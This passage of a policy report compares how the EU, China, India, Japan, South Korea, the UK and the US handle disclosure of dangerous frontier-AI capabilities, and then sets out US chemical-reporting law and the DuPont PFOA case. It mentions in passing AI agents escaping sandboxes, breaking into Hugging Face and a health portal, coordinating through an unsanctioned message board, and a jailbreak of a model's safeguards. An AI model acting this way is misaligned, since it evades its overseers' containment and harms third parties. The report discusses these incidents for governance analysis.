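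That argument is strong for a model the developer intends to sell in the EU, but much weaker for one it intends to keep in-house. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) addresses some internal use. A model normally counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. An exemption applies only if the use is purely internal and not essential to any product or service, nobody's rights are affected, and the model poses no systemic risk, a condition that frontier models fail.

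Internal deployment can therefore bring a frontier model under the Act, but this may depend on where the model is used. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes the developer's own use "in the Union", so a company whose staff used a model only in California could argue that it had not put the model into service. The European Commission's *General FAQ* interprets the Act more broadly, to cover models used in internal processes that are essential to a product or service, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A developer might dispute whether an experimental model met either condition.

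The exemption for research does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data. An agent's escape onto the internet fits that definition poorly, so this limit on the exemption may not apply. OpenAI, for example, did not intend to test its agents on RubyGems or Hugging Face.

The Hugging Face case was comparatively easy to fit within the Act because one of the two models behind the agents had been released, but lawyers still disagree about whether it was reportable. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider it reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably did not cover it, because it caused none of the listed harms. An attack by an unreleased model alone would be harder to fit within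 the Act.

A limited release like that of Mythos Preview creates a similar problem. A developer that gave early access only to companies outside the EU could argue that it had not placed the model on the EU market and so did not have to send the AI Office a Model Report. But European hospitals would be just as exposed to the model's abilities.

### How the AI Office can find out more

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had powers that could make up for a missing or incomplete report. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets it demand the documents that developers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission can fine developers for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer that had recorded the hospital test would have to disclose the result if the request covered it.

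The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows this when documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its panel of scientists. The office can request access to the model through its programming interface or by other means, including the source code. Officials could use this access to check a claim that a model cannot break into hospital software.

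The European Commission says it can also require a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A company with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of €300 million, which is more likely to affect its decisions than California's maximum of $1 million. Help Net Security also describes an anonymous channel for developers' employees and contractors to report concerns. A tester could use it to tell the AI Office about the hospital result if the company preferred to wait.

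The office prefers to begin with informal discussions, which produced some early information. A Commission official said OpenAI and Anthropic had both described their summer incidents to the Commission before announcing them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 29 August the office sent its first formal requests for information. One group concerned model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The other went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data.

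The EU AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after judging the documents they had voluntarily disclosed insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Fischer and Presta say the office opened an investigation, but Mondaq classes a request for information as a preliminary step before formal proceedings. The published accounts mention no fine and no model evaluation by the office.

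These powers are considerable, but they work best once officials have some reason for suspicion. They also depend on how the dispute over the EU market is resolved. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, and a developer could raise the same objection to a request about a model it had never released.

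### China's filing and incident rules

China requires providers of some AI services to file information before launch. The main rule is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued in 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms.

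These assessments mostly cover what a chatbot might say. The national standard used for them lists 31 risks, including content that undermines the state, discriminates against people or infringes their rights. A developer can satisfy much of the standard by showing that its model refuses forbidden questions, which reveals little about whether the model could find an unknown flaw in hospital software.

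The filing duty also begins too late for the hospital case. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so the rule does not cover unreleased models or models that a company uses only internally. Even a developer that published its model's weights might argue that it was not providing a service. This matters because Chinese companies produce the best open-weight models.

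After launch, Article 14 requires a provider to act against unlawful content and illegal uses of its service and report them to the authorities. This can lead to a report before anyone is hurt, such as when a user tries to plan a cyberattack. But the duty depends on what users do or what the service produces for them, and the unreleased model in the hospital case has no users outside the company.

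China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents set shorter reporting deadlines than the EU's. Under the *Measures for the Administration of National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting*, in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report sufficiently serious incidents within one hour, and most other network operators within four. The rules cover events that harm networks, information systems or data and negatively affect the country, society or the economy. A leak of more than a million people's personal information is one threshold for reporting. An unreleased model could cause such an incident by escaping, but a successful test on an isolated machine would not count.

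Another Chinese rule comes closer to requiring disclosure before harm. Baker McKenzie's *Cyber trends and risk mitigation* lists the provisions on security vulnerabilities in network products among the country's main cybersecurity rules. Issued in 2021, they require a product's maker to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires a report only once attackers are using the flaw.

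If the hospital program's maker sells it in China and the AI developer tells the maker about the flaw, the maker would have two days to inform the ministry. The provisions encourage but do not require people who find flaws in other companies' products to report them to the ministry. Officials could therefore learn exactly how to break into the program without being told that an AI model had worked out the method.

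## How do innovation-oriented frameworks treat dangerous capabilities held by a few developers?

India, Japan and the UK have put few binding duties on companies that develop AI, and the US federal government has taken a similar approach since January 2025. These innovation-oriented frameworks rely mainly on voluntary commitments, existing law and promotion of the industry. Officials step in when they see AI causing harm, so they cannot respond to a dangerous capability while only its developer knows about it.

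### Regulating uses, not models

A committee led by the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran wrote the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) for India's IT ministry. The guidelines recommend that each sector's regulator govern the uses of AI and that no one regulate the underlying technology. The central bank, for example, would be responsible for AI in finance.

The committee also thinks existing laws cover many of the risks. For example, prosecutors can already use India's IT and criminal laws against someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake. The committee therefore sees no need for a separate AI law at this stage. Under "Innovation over Restraint", one of its seven principles, governments should put responsible innovation ahead of caution, all else being equal. The committee wants India to assess risks using empirical evidence of harm and advises regulators to avoid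 licences and mandatory approvals unless necessary.

Many governments now share this outlook. According to MeriTalk, the declaration from the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi stressed voluntary, industry-led measures, while the declaration from the first such summit, in 2023, focused heavily on safety.

Regulating uses makes sense for most AI. The same model can help a teacher or a fraudster, and a banking regulator understands loans better than a new AI agency would. But suppose that in the hospital case, the hospitals are in India and the developer testing the unreleased model is in California. India's health authorities supervise hospitals, but no hospital has deployed the model, so they have no use to regulate. The developer broke no law by testing its own copy of a program, and nobody has been hurt, so there is no evidence of harm. India also has no domestic company to question.

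The committee told regulators to prioritize threats to life and livelihood as well as present harms. This lets them act on a danger before anyone is injured, but only if they know about it.

### When one company holds the capability

A dangerous capability is concentrated when one or a few developers have it before others can match it or defend against it. Concentration is safer in one respect than wide availability, because criminals can't use a model that only its developer can access. It also gives defenders some time to prepare, if they know about the capability.

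Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its rivals, and a company that makes hospital software needs four months to find and fix the flaws the new model can exploit and get the fixes to its customers. If the company gets access to the model immediately, it finishes two months before the rival models arrive, but if it first hears about the model after four months, it finishes two months after they arrive. The developer's actual lead may be shorter than six months, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos Preview on one of the UK government's hacking tests.

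During those months the developer decides who gets to prepare, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A hospital in Delhi may run the same vulnerable program as one in Boston, but neither the Delhi hospital nor the Indian government had a say in Anthropic's choice.

Indian officials had noticed that AI was concentrated in a few companies, but they mostly treated this as a problem of unequal access. In a foreword to the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's most senior civil servant, described the concentration of computing power, data and models among a few global players as a critical challenge. The government responded by offering Indian researchers and companies more than 38,000 graphics processors at subsidised rates and agreeing to cover up to a quarter of the computing costs of four start-ups building Indian models. The *Guidelines* also list market concentration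 as a risk, but on the grounds that it could disrupt the supply of AI.

These subsidies may make India less dependent on foreign models in the long run, but they would not help an Indian bank find out that a foreign model can already break into its software.

Concentration also makes regulation easier. Much of the resistance to AI laws comes from a fear of burdening thousands of small firms. A duty to report concentrated capabilities would apply to only a few companies, most of them very large.

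### India's plans before Mythos

India briefly tried a much stricter approach. On 1 March 2024, after Google's Gemini chatbot gave a controversial answer about the prime minister, the IT ministry told online platforms to get the government's permission before offering unreliable or "under-tested" AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors objected. Two weeks later the ministry dropped the permission requirement and asked companies to label such models instead.

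The permission rule would not have helped in the hospital case because it concerned products that might give Indian users bad answers, not unreleased models that might attack Indian computers. But officials learned from the episode that a hastily written approval rule could provoke the whole industry, which makes the committee's later warning against mandatory approvals easier to understand.

The committee proposed a national database of AI incidents. Companies and individuals would report to it voluntarily and confidentially, without the threat of penalties, which would remove one reason to hide problems. However, the main text of the *India AI Governance Guidelines* uses a definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, under which an incident must lead to a specific harm. The glossary's broader definition also includes a system behaving unpredictably in a way that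 could cause harm. Mythos Preview's escape from its sandbox during testing would count only under the broader definition. The hospital test would count under neither, because the model did what its testers asked.

The committee also wanted the government to strengthen India's new AI Safety Institute, which would test AI systems and advise officials and companies. A separate group of experts would brief ministers on new AI capabilities, among other matters. These bodies could give India people who understand warnings about AI, but the guidelines give neither body the power to demand test results or access to a model.

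The closest thing to pre-harm disclosure is a request that companies publish reports on the risks their systems pose in India and send sensitive parts to regulators confidentially. The request is voluntary and meant for those who develop or deploy AI in India. A company that trained a model in California and had not yet released it could reasonably conclude that the request did not apply.

The committee warned that AI systems might communicate with each other covertly and work together in ways that increased security risks. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board during the attack on Hugging Face. To address such risks, the committee had recommended forecasting exercises, monitoring and human oversight at critical points. Its plan left drafting new laws for emerging capabilities to the long term.

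### India asks for access

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview five months after the guidelines came out. India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called the threat unprecedented and complained that little was known about the model, according to ThePrint. Her government told banks to secure their systems and asked their trade association to set up a way to respond to attacks. On 26 April CERT-In, India's cyber-incident agency, issued a high-severity advisory about frontier models.

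These precautions were sensible, and officials did not need an AI law to take them. But they were responding to a public announcement, and they had to ask for help to find out what the model could do to Indian software. Kumar (2026), in *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access*, reports that by late April the Indian government was negotiating with Anthropic and the US government to get access for Indian firms.

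Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026) reports that by late May, the software companies Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were testing their products for flaws that Mythos might exploit. Infosys was particularly concerned about Finacle, its widely used banking program. After nearly two months of talks between India and the US, Anthropic expanded access to Mythos to about 150 more organisations, including Indian ones, according to MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors*.

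India got access, and flexible diplomacy may have been faster than passing a law. But India has an enormous market and some of the world's largest software companies. A smaller country that runs the same banking software might have had to wait longer. And the talks could begin only because Anthropic had announced the model. Otherwise, India would not have known what to ask for.

Indian ministers may be reconsidering their approach. In July 2026, the press reported that the government was preparing a law on AI. Such a law would affect the hospital case only if it covered models that nobody yet offers in India.

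### Japan, South Korea and the UK

Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, created a national strategy centre and relies on non-binding guidelines to encourage companies to behave well. Businesses are expected to cooperate with government policy but face no fines under the Act if they don't. The government can study cases in which improper development or use of AI has infringed people's rights and advise the businesses involved. An official could use these provisions to question a developer after something had gone wrong, but the provisions do not require the developer to report a worrying test result.

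South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, promotes the industry but also places safety duties on companies with the largest models. Its implementing decree applies these duties to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same order of magnitude as California's threshold. A company with such a system must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry.

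South Korea's Act is an important exception to the usual approach because the ministry can receive a risk assessment before anyone is injured. A Korean developer that ran the hospital test would have good reason to include the result in its assessment. The duty is weaker against foreign companies, because the Act covers conduct abroad only if it affects Korea's market or users, and an unreleased American model may not. The Act's highest fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which would do little to deter a large developer that preferred not to disclose.

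The UK relies on its existing regulators to apply general principles such as safety, fairness and accountability. In 2024 the government promised legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. It focused on the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models with their developers' agreement.

The institute's record is the best evidence for a voluntary approach. It tested Mythos Preview while the European Commission, which had a detailed AI law and a code of practice, was still asking for access. The UK had staff who could test a frontier model properly, and developers apparently found the staff's work useful. But the institute tests only what developers agree to show it. A company could refuse to show officials a particular model, and the UK public would have no way to find out what the institute had missed.

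### The US gives up a reporting duty

The US federal government required developers to report dangerous capabilities before it had an innovation-oriented framework. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Companies developing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, the security of their model weights and the results of their safety tests. Until the government issued testing guidance, these reports had to include the results of any tests of a model's ability to find software flaws and develop exploits for them.

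That order would have required the developer in the hospital case to report its result even if no incident had occurred and the model had not been released. The duty had a familiar weakness, since a company that had not run the test had no result to report. Still, it came closer to requiring disclosure before harm than any of the three state laws.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finished it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. CGTN (2026) calls the order a light-touch measure that relied heavily on voluntary commitments, so revoking it did not remove a heavy burden.

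Some voluntary cooperation survived the change of administration. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, test their major models before and after release. The new administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Outside testing can reveal more than a company's written summary, but a developer could choose which models to offer and when.

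### A secret voluntary framework

After Mythos Preview, the White House wanted earlier access to the most capable models. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. According to Tom's Hardware, an earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

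The order could help in the hospital case. It told officials to form a clearinghouse through which companies and the government could find software flaws and distribute fixes. It also asked them to give organisations such as rural hospitals access to defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. If the developer volunteered its findings, the government would have a way to use them.

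But the developer could also decline. The 30 days end when the company releases the model to trusted partners, so a company that kept a model for its own use would have no release date to count back from. Axios reported that officials at an August briefing encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. Submitting late would give the government a more accurate picture of the finished product, but the review would miss much of the period when employees were already using the model.

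The White House decided not to publish the framework officials designed under the order. Fortune (2026) reports that the public does not know the threshold for covered models or which trusted partners will get early access. Classifying the hacking test is reasonable because its details could help an attacker, but keeping the rest of the framework secret is harder to justify. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the framework. Unless it is published, a hospital or a foreign government cannot tell which models officials have a chance to examine, and a small developer cannot tell what officials will expect if its next model is unusually capable.

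### Suspending Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The order of 2 June states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licences for releasing them. In a letter of 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different authority to impose the licence requirement that led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban on access by foreign nationals included Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

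The department did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes it as an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular company now needs a licence for a particular export. The department cited an export regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China. It also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

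Whether these rules covered the models depends on what counts as an export. US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. A foreign Anthropic employee who handles a model's weights could receive technology in this way, while an ordinary user receives only answers and never sees the weights. The department had explained in 2016 that potential access to technology did not count as releasing it.

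Officials could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the rules do not treat sharing a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can reverse-engineer its source code. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the government's authority plausible, partly because a model's answers might contain controlled information about how to attack computers. But he doubts that this alone could justify a ban on all foreign use. One litigant challenged the directive in court on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later.

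The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known. It later tested other models, some much weaker, and all of them could reproduce the single exploit in Amazon's report.

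Anthropic's account of the evidence is more detailed, and the government has published little that would contradict it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The company restored both models on 1 July, but at first offered Mythos 5 only to a group of US organisations.

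The episode shows the drawbacks of governing without rules, whoever was right about the jailbreak. The government had no published standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify intervention, and Anthropic acknowledges that the industry had none either. Officials learned of the problem from a business partner that happened to investigate. They then used a blunt power, designed for other purposes, to withdraw a product with hundreds of millions of users. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) warns that the government may have no alternative to one-off private orders unless it accepts broader AI safety rules.

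Anthropic wants a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process. The company has an interest in fair procedures because its own model is at stake, but that doesn't make its argument wrong. Regular reports on several companies' models would have let an official check whether Fable 5 was unusual before ordering its withdrawal.

The government went beyond Anthropic and also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first, according to DW. Such a request can protect the public faster than legislation can, but outsiders cannot easily tell what evidence it is based on or whether officials treat competitors equally.

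### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

The accord asks each company for four layers of control:

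- monitoring of its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Under the agreement, the companies must also try to prevent their models from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the agreement creates no legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

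The accord improves on the June framework in one respect, because its first layer covers training as well as release. In the hospital case, the developer's monitoring should record what the model did, and the internal team, the auditor and the board committee could all learn of it. But none of them is a public authority, and the four layers do not include a report to one. The auditor mainly checks whether the company's controls work, as they did in the hospital case.

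Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document neither appoints a common auditor nor prescribes a testing method, so much will depend on who the auditors are and what they examine. A careful auditor could notice that a company had failed to test hospital software or had given up too soon, but a company could choose an auditor that was unlikely to check.

On 3 December the companies and the White House agreed on a timetable. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, a deadline that *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) also reports. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) reports that the companies must have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then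 to review their compliance.

Those deadlines make the accord more concrete than most voluntary commitments. The accord also keeps officials and companies in contact. At the December meeting, they discussed recent AI discoveries in cryptography, which the government did not consider an immediate and widespread threat. Officials can therefore learn about dangerous capabilities without a reporting law, as long as the companies keep raising them.

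### How well does the case for restraint hold up?

Nobody knows exactly which AI capabilities will cause serious harm, so a government that guesses may regulate the wrong thing. State laws on frontier AI show that this worry is justified. California legislators defined a critical safety incident in 2025, and within a year lawyers were arguing over whether the definition covered the break-in at Hugging Face. Voluntary frameworks are easier to change. The White House went from an executive order to a framework to a signed accord in four months, much less time than Congress usually needs.

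But uncertainty is a weak reason not to collect information. India's committee wanted better evidence before it recommended binding rules, and developers' test results would be some of the best available. The government can require companies to report those results without deciding in advance what they may build. Regulators could learn from a few years of reports and then drop the requirement or replace it with something better.

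The burden on companies is a stronger argument against requiring licences than against requiring reports. A company that needs approval before every release may lose months waiting for a decision. Sending an existing test report to an authority takes a few days of staff time, plus any spending on security and legal advice. Start-ups would struggle with demanding testing requirements, but they are unlikely to have a concentrated capability. If one does, the danger to hospitals does not depend on the company's revenue.

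Secrecy can also put small firms at a disadvantage in a voluntary system. Axios reports that officials briefed selected companies on the framework in August, while companies that were not invited did not know what it contained. A published duty with a clear threshold would at least give them the same information as OpenAI and Google.

Competition with China raises a more serious concern, since American rules do not bind Chinese developers. The June framework covers closed models and explicitly leaves open models unrestricted after release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes an industry adviser who said the framework was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. A US reporting law would have the same gap, and if it delayed American companies, it could help Chinese ones catch up.

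However, a confidential report need not delay a release. It could help the US use its lead by giving the government more time to protect hospitals and banks before a Chinese company published a similar model. The real competitive risk is that rivals might learn how the model works from a leaked report, which is a reason to protect the report.

Voluntary cooperation worked best in 2026 when a developer wanted to cooperate and officials had the skills to make use of it, as with the UK institute's tests of Mythos Preview. It did little when developers withheld information. OpenAI took a month to tell Australia that one of its agents had got into a government health portal, and the voluntary frameworks did not oblige it to report sooner.

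### What can a country without a frontier developer demand?

A government has the most influence over foreign companies that want to do business in its territory. It could require any developer that sells a frontier model there to appoint a local representative and submit the same safety reports the developer gives to regulators elsewhere. South Korea already requires large foreign AI companies to have a domestic representative. Copying existing reports would cost little, and a large market such as India could probably insist on them. If a small country insisted, developers might stop offering their models there, and its hospitals would remain just as vulnerable to attacks from abroad.

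Even a government with a large domestic market has less influence over an unreleased model. The developer has no sales there for the government to threaten to restrict, and officials may not know that the model exists.

India also wanted Anthropic to host its Claude models on Indian soil, because officials did not want banks and telecoms companies to depend on computers under foreign jurisdiction, according to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*. Local hosting would make the service easier for India to supervise, but it would not necessarily let officials see the developer's test results. It would also mean sending the model's weights abroad. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest case for US export controls, so India would need American permission to host the models locally.

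June's directive demonstrated that dependence. A foreign bank using Mythos 5 to find flaws in its software would have lost access overnight because of a letter to Anthropic, a US company. When Anthropic began restoring access, it started with US organisations, and foreign partners had to wait for further talks with the US government.

An Indian software maker can fix a flaw without using the model that found it, as long as the developer describes the flaw properly. So besides requesting access to the model, India could ask frontier developers to report serious flaws in widely used Indian software to CERT-In as well as to the maker. Most developers would have little reason to refuse, since they already report flaws privately to software makers. CERT-In would then know which programs needed urgent attention, and a sudden run of difficult flaws reported by one developer might suggest that it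 had a new and unusually capable model.

To learn about the capability itself, India would probably need an agreement with the US government or a network of national safety institutes that shared their findings. Such an agreement could cover unreleased models, but US officials can pass on only what they know. Since Executive Order 14110 was revoked, no federal rule has required a developer to tell them what the hospital test found.

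## Which laws in other fields require disclosure of a danger before injury?

US law already requires chemical makers, sellers of consumer goods and suppliers of nuclear equipment to report a serious risk when they learn of it, even if it hasn't hurt anyone. Pilots have no such duty, but the government offers them limited immunity if they report near misses. None of these arrangements covers an AI model that can break into hospital software, but they have existed for about fifty years, long enough to show how disclosure duties work and fail.

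| Rule | What prompts a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic Substances Control Act, section 8(e) | Information that reasonably supports a conclusion of substantial risk from a chemical | 30 days | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
| Consumer Product Safety Act, section 15(b) | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product breaks a safety rule, has a potentially hazardous defect or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury | 24 hours, after up to 10 working days of investigation | Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) |
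| Nuclear rule 10 CFR Part 21 | A defect that could create a substantial safety hazard | 2 days after a responsible officer learns of it, following up to 60 days of evaluation | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | A near miss or other safety problem (voluntary) | 10 days, to qualify for immunity | NASA |

### Chemicals

Section 8(e) took effect on 1 January 1977. Under EPA guidance published in the Federal Register (2003), whether a risk is "substantial" depends on how serious and how likely the effect is. The company may not weigh the chemical's economic benefits against the risk. For cancer, birth defects and other very serious effects, the chemical's presence on the market is enough evidence of exposure.

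A company may have to report a chemical's dangers to the EPA even without evidence that it has harmed a person. *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, a set of EPA answers to companies' questions, calls for even preliminary results from animal studies, whether or not the company thinks they apply to humans. The duty also covers chemicals made for product research, so it can begin before anything is for sale. A similar rule for AI could cover the developer in the hospital case, whose model has not left the company.

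Under the guidance, a company has information as soon as any employee who can appreciate its significance has it. The company doesn't have to search for dangers, but it is responsible for what a prudent company in its position would know, and the EPA does not accept negligence or deliberate avoidance as an excuse. Employees who understand the danger also have a duty to report it. A company can take over that duty by setting up an internal procedure, but it must then tell employees in writing whether it passed their information to the EPA and, if it did not, that they have a right to report it themselves. In the hospital case, the 30 days would start when the testers understood their result, not when a summary reached the board.

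The EPA can publish most of what it receives because the Act generally denies confidentiality to health and safety studies, though companies can keep details of how they make a chemical confidential. The maximum civil penalty is $49,772 per violation, according to the online federal regulations (eCFR), and each day a company fails to report counts as a separate violation. For knowing or wilful violations, the U.S. Code allows criminal fines of up to $50,000 a day and up to a year in prison.

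The duty produces a steady supply of reports at modest cost. The EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)* counts 25,222 initial notices between January 1977 and mid-December 2025. The agency now expects about 552 a year from 35 companies, up from its previous estimate of 343, according to the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). Each notice takes a company about 50 hours and costs about $5,100. The EPA uses the notices to decide which chemicals to study first and which tests to order. Many companies have told the agency that they responded to their findings by warning workers, changing labels or stopping production. These are the companies' own accounts, but they suggest that having to write a report can make a company act on its findings.

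The agency has been less reliable at handling the notices. In October 2025 it announced that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000, which had grown over the previous four years. Staff flagged 920 of them as high interest (EPA, 2025). The agency's risk assessors could have looked up any of these notices, but nobody had sorted them or alerted the right offices. The EPA also stopped posting notices online regularly after the employee who did most of that work retired in December 2018, and did not resume until January 2022 (EPA, 2022). The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (2021) drew attention to the gap in publication.

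Nearly all notices come from large and medium-sized companies, mainly because they can afford toxicity tests, according to the EPA. Small companies may also sell dangerous chemicals, but they are less likely to discover the danger.

### What DuPont knew about PFOA

DuPont's handling of the chemical PFOA shows how long a company could ignore section 8(e). DuPont had used PFOA in connection with Teflon products since 1951 at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1981 it tested the blood of pregnant workers and found that at least one had passed the chemical to her fetus. EPA (2013) calls this the first direct evidence that PFOA crosses the human placenta. DuPont had the information by 15 June 1981. EPA guidance at the time allowed 15 working days to report it, so a report was due in early July, but DuPont didn't send one.

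DuPont also sampled the drinking water in homes and businesses near the plant. By 1987 it understood that PFOA levels in the homes' water exceeded the company's own guideline of one part per billion, and it confirmed this in 1988 and 1991. It did not report those results either.

The EPA gave DuPont two opportunities to correct the omission. In 1991 the agency invited companies to search their files for old, unreported studies in return for a cap on penalties. DuPont was one of 123 companies that settled under this programme, but it did not hand over the 1981 blood results. In May 1997 the EPA asked DuPont, under the plant's hazardous-waste permit, for the known toxicological information about PFOA. DuPont replied a month later and again left out the blood results, and officials did not know enough to recognise that the answer was incomplete.

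The information came out because of a lawsuit. On 6 March 2001, almost 20 years after the blood tests, Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont over contaminated drinking water, sent the EPA internal company documents he had obtained in the litigation. The EPA filed its first complaint in July 2004, and within a month DuPont received new blood results from twelve people who lived near the plant. Their PFOA levels ranged from 15.7 to 128 parts per billion, compared with about 5 in the general population. DuPont also failed to report these results on time, and Bilott sent them to the EPA in September. During settlement talks that winter, DuPont gave the agency 41 boxes of documents, in which officials found three 1997 rat studies that the company should have reported.

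The EPA alleged seven violations of section 8(e) and one of hazardous-waste law. It calculated the largest possible penalty for withholding the 1981 blood results by adding up the days:

(5,709 days × $25,000) + (1,495 days × $27,500) = about $183.8 million

In December 2005 DuPont settled all eight counts by agreeing to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on research and school science projects. It did not admit liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*. The penalty was the largest administrative penalty the EPA had ever obtained, but it equaled a few hours of DuPont's sales, which were about $27 billion that year.

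The EPA thought it would probably win at trial but that it could still lose most of the potential penalty for several reasons. DuPont could argue that its silence about the workers had not directly disrupted the agency's work because it had already submitted similar results from animals. If a judge agreed, the maximum penalty for the blood results would fall to about $6.1 million. A five-year limit on penalties could have reduced that maximum to $16.6 million. The EPA's own programme for old studies had also made the rules on contaminated water so confusing that the judge reported "great difficulty making sense" of the documents.

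EPA reports that the chemical industry submitted significantly more notices after the agency filed its first complaint, so the case probably had some deterrent effect. Private lawsuits cost DuPont far more. In 2017, DuPont and Chemours, the company that had taken over the plant, agreed to pay about $671 million to settle roughly 3,550 claims from people who said the contaminated water had made them ill. But by 2005, researchers had found PFOA in the blood of 95% of the Americans they tested.

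On any ordinary reading, section 8(e) required DuPont to report the 1981 results. The main problem was that nobody outside the company could learn that the results existed, so DuPont could stay silent for two decades.

### Consumer products

Section 15(b) gives companies much less time. CPSC's *When do I need to report a hazardous product?* tells them to report within 24 hours of obtaining the relevant information, without waiting to be certain that the law requires it. A company that is unsure can investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days. After that, the CPSC presumes that the company knows whatever a reasonable and diligent investigation would have found, even if its own investigation was slow or inadequate.

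CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions* states that a company must report a hazard even if nobody has been hurt. It adds that a report does not automatically lead to a recall, which gives companies one less reason to hesitate to report.

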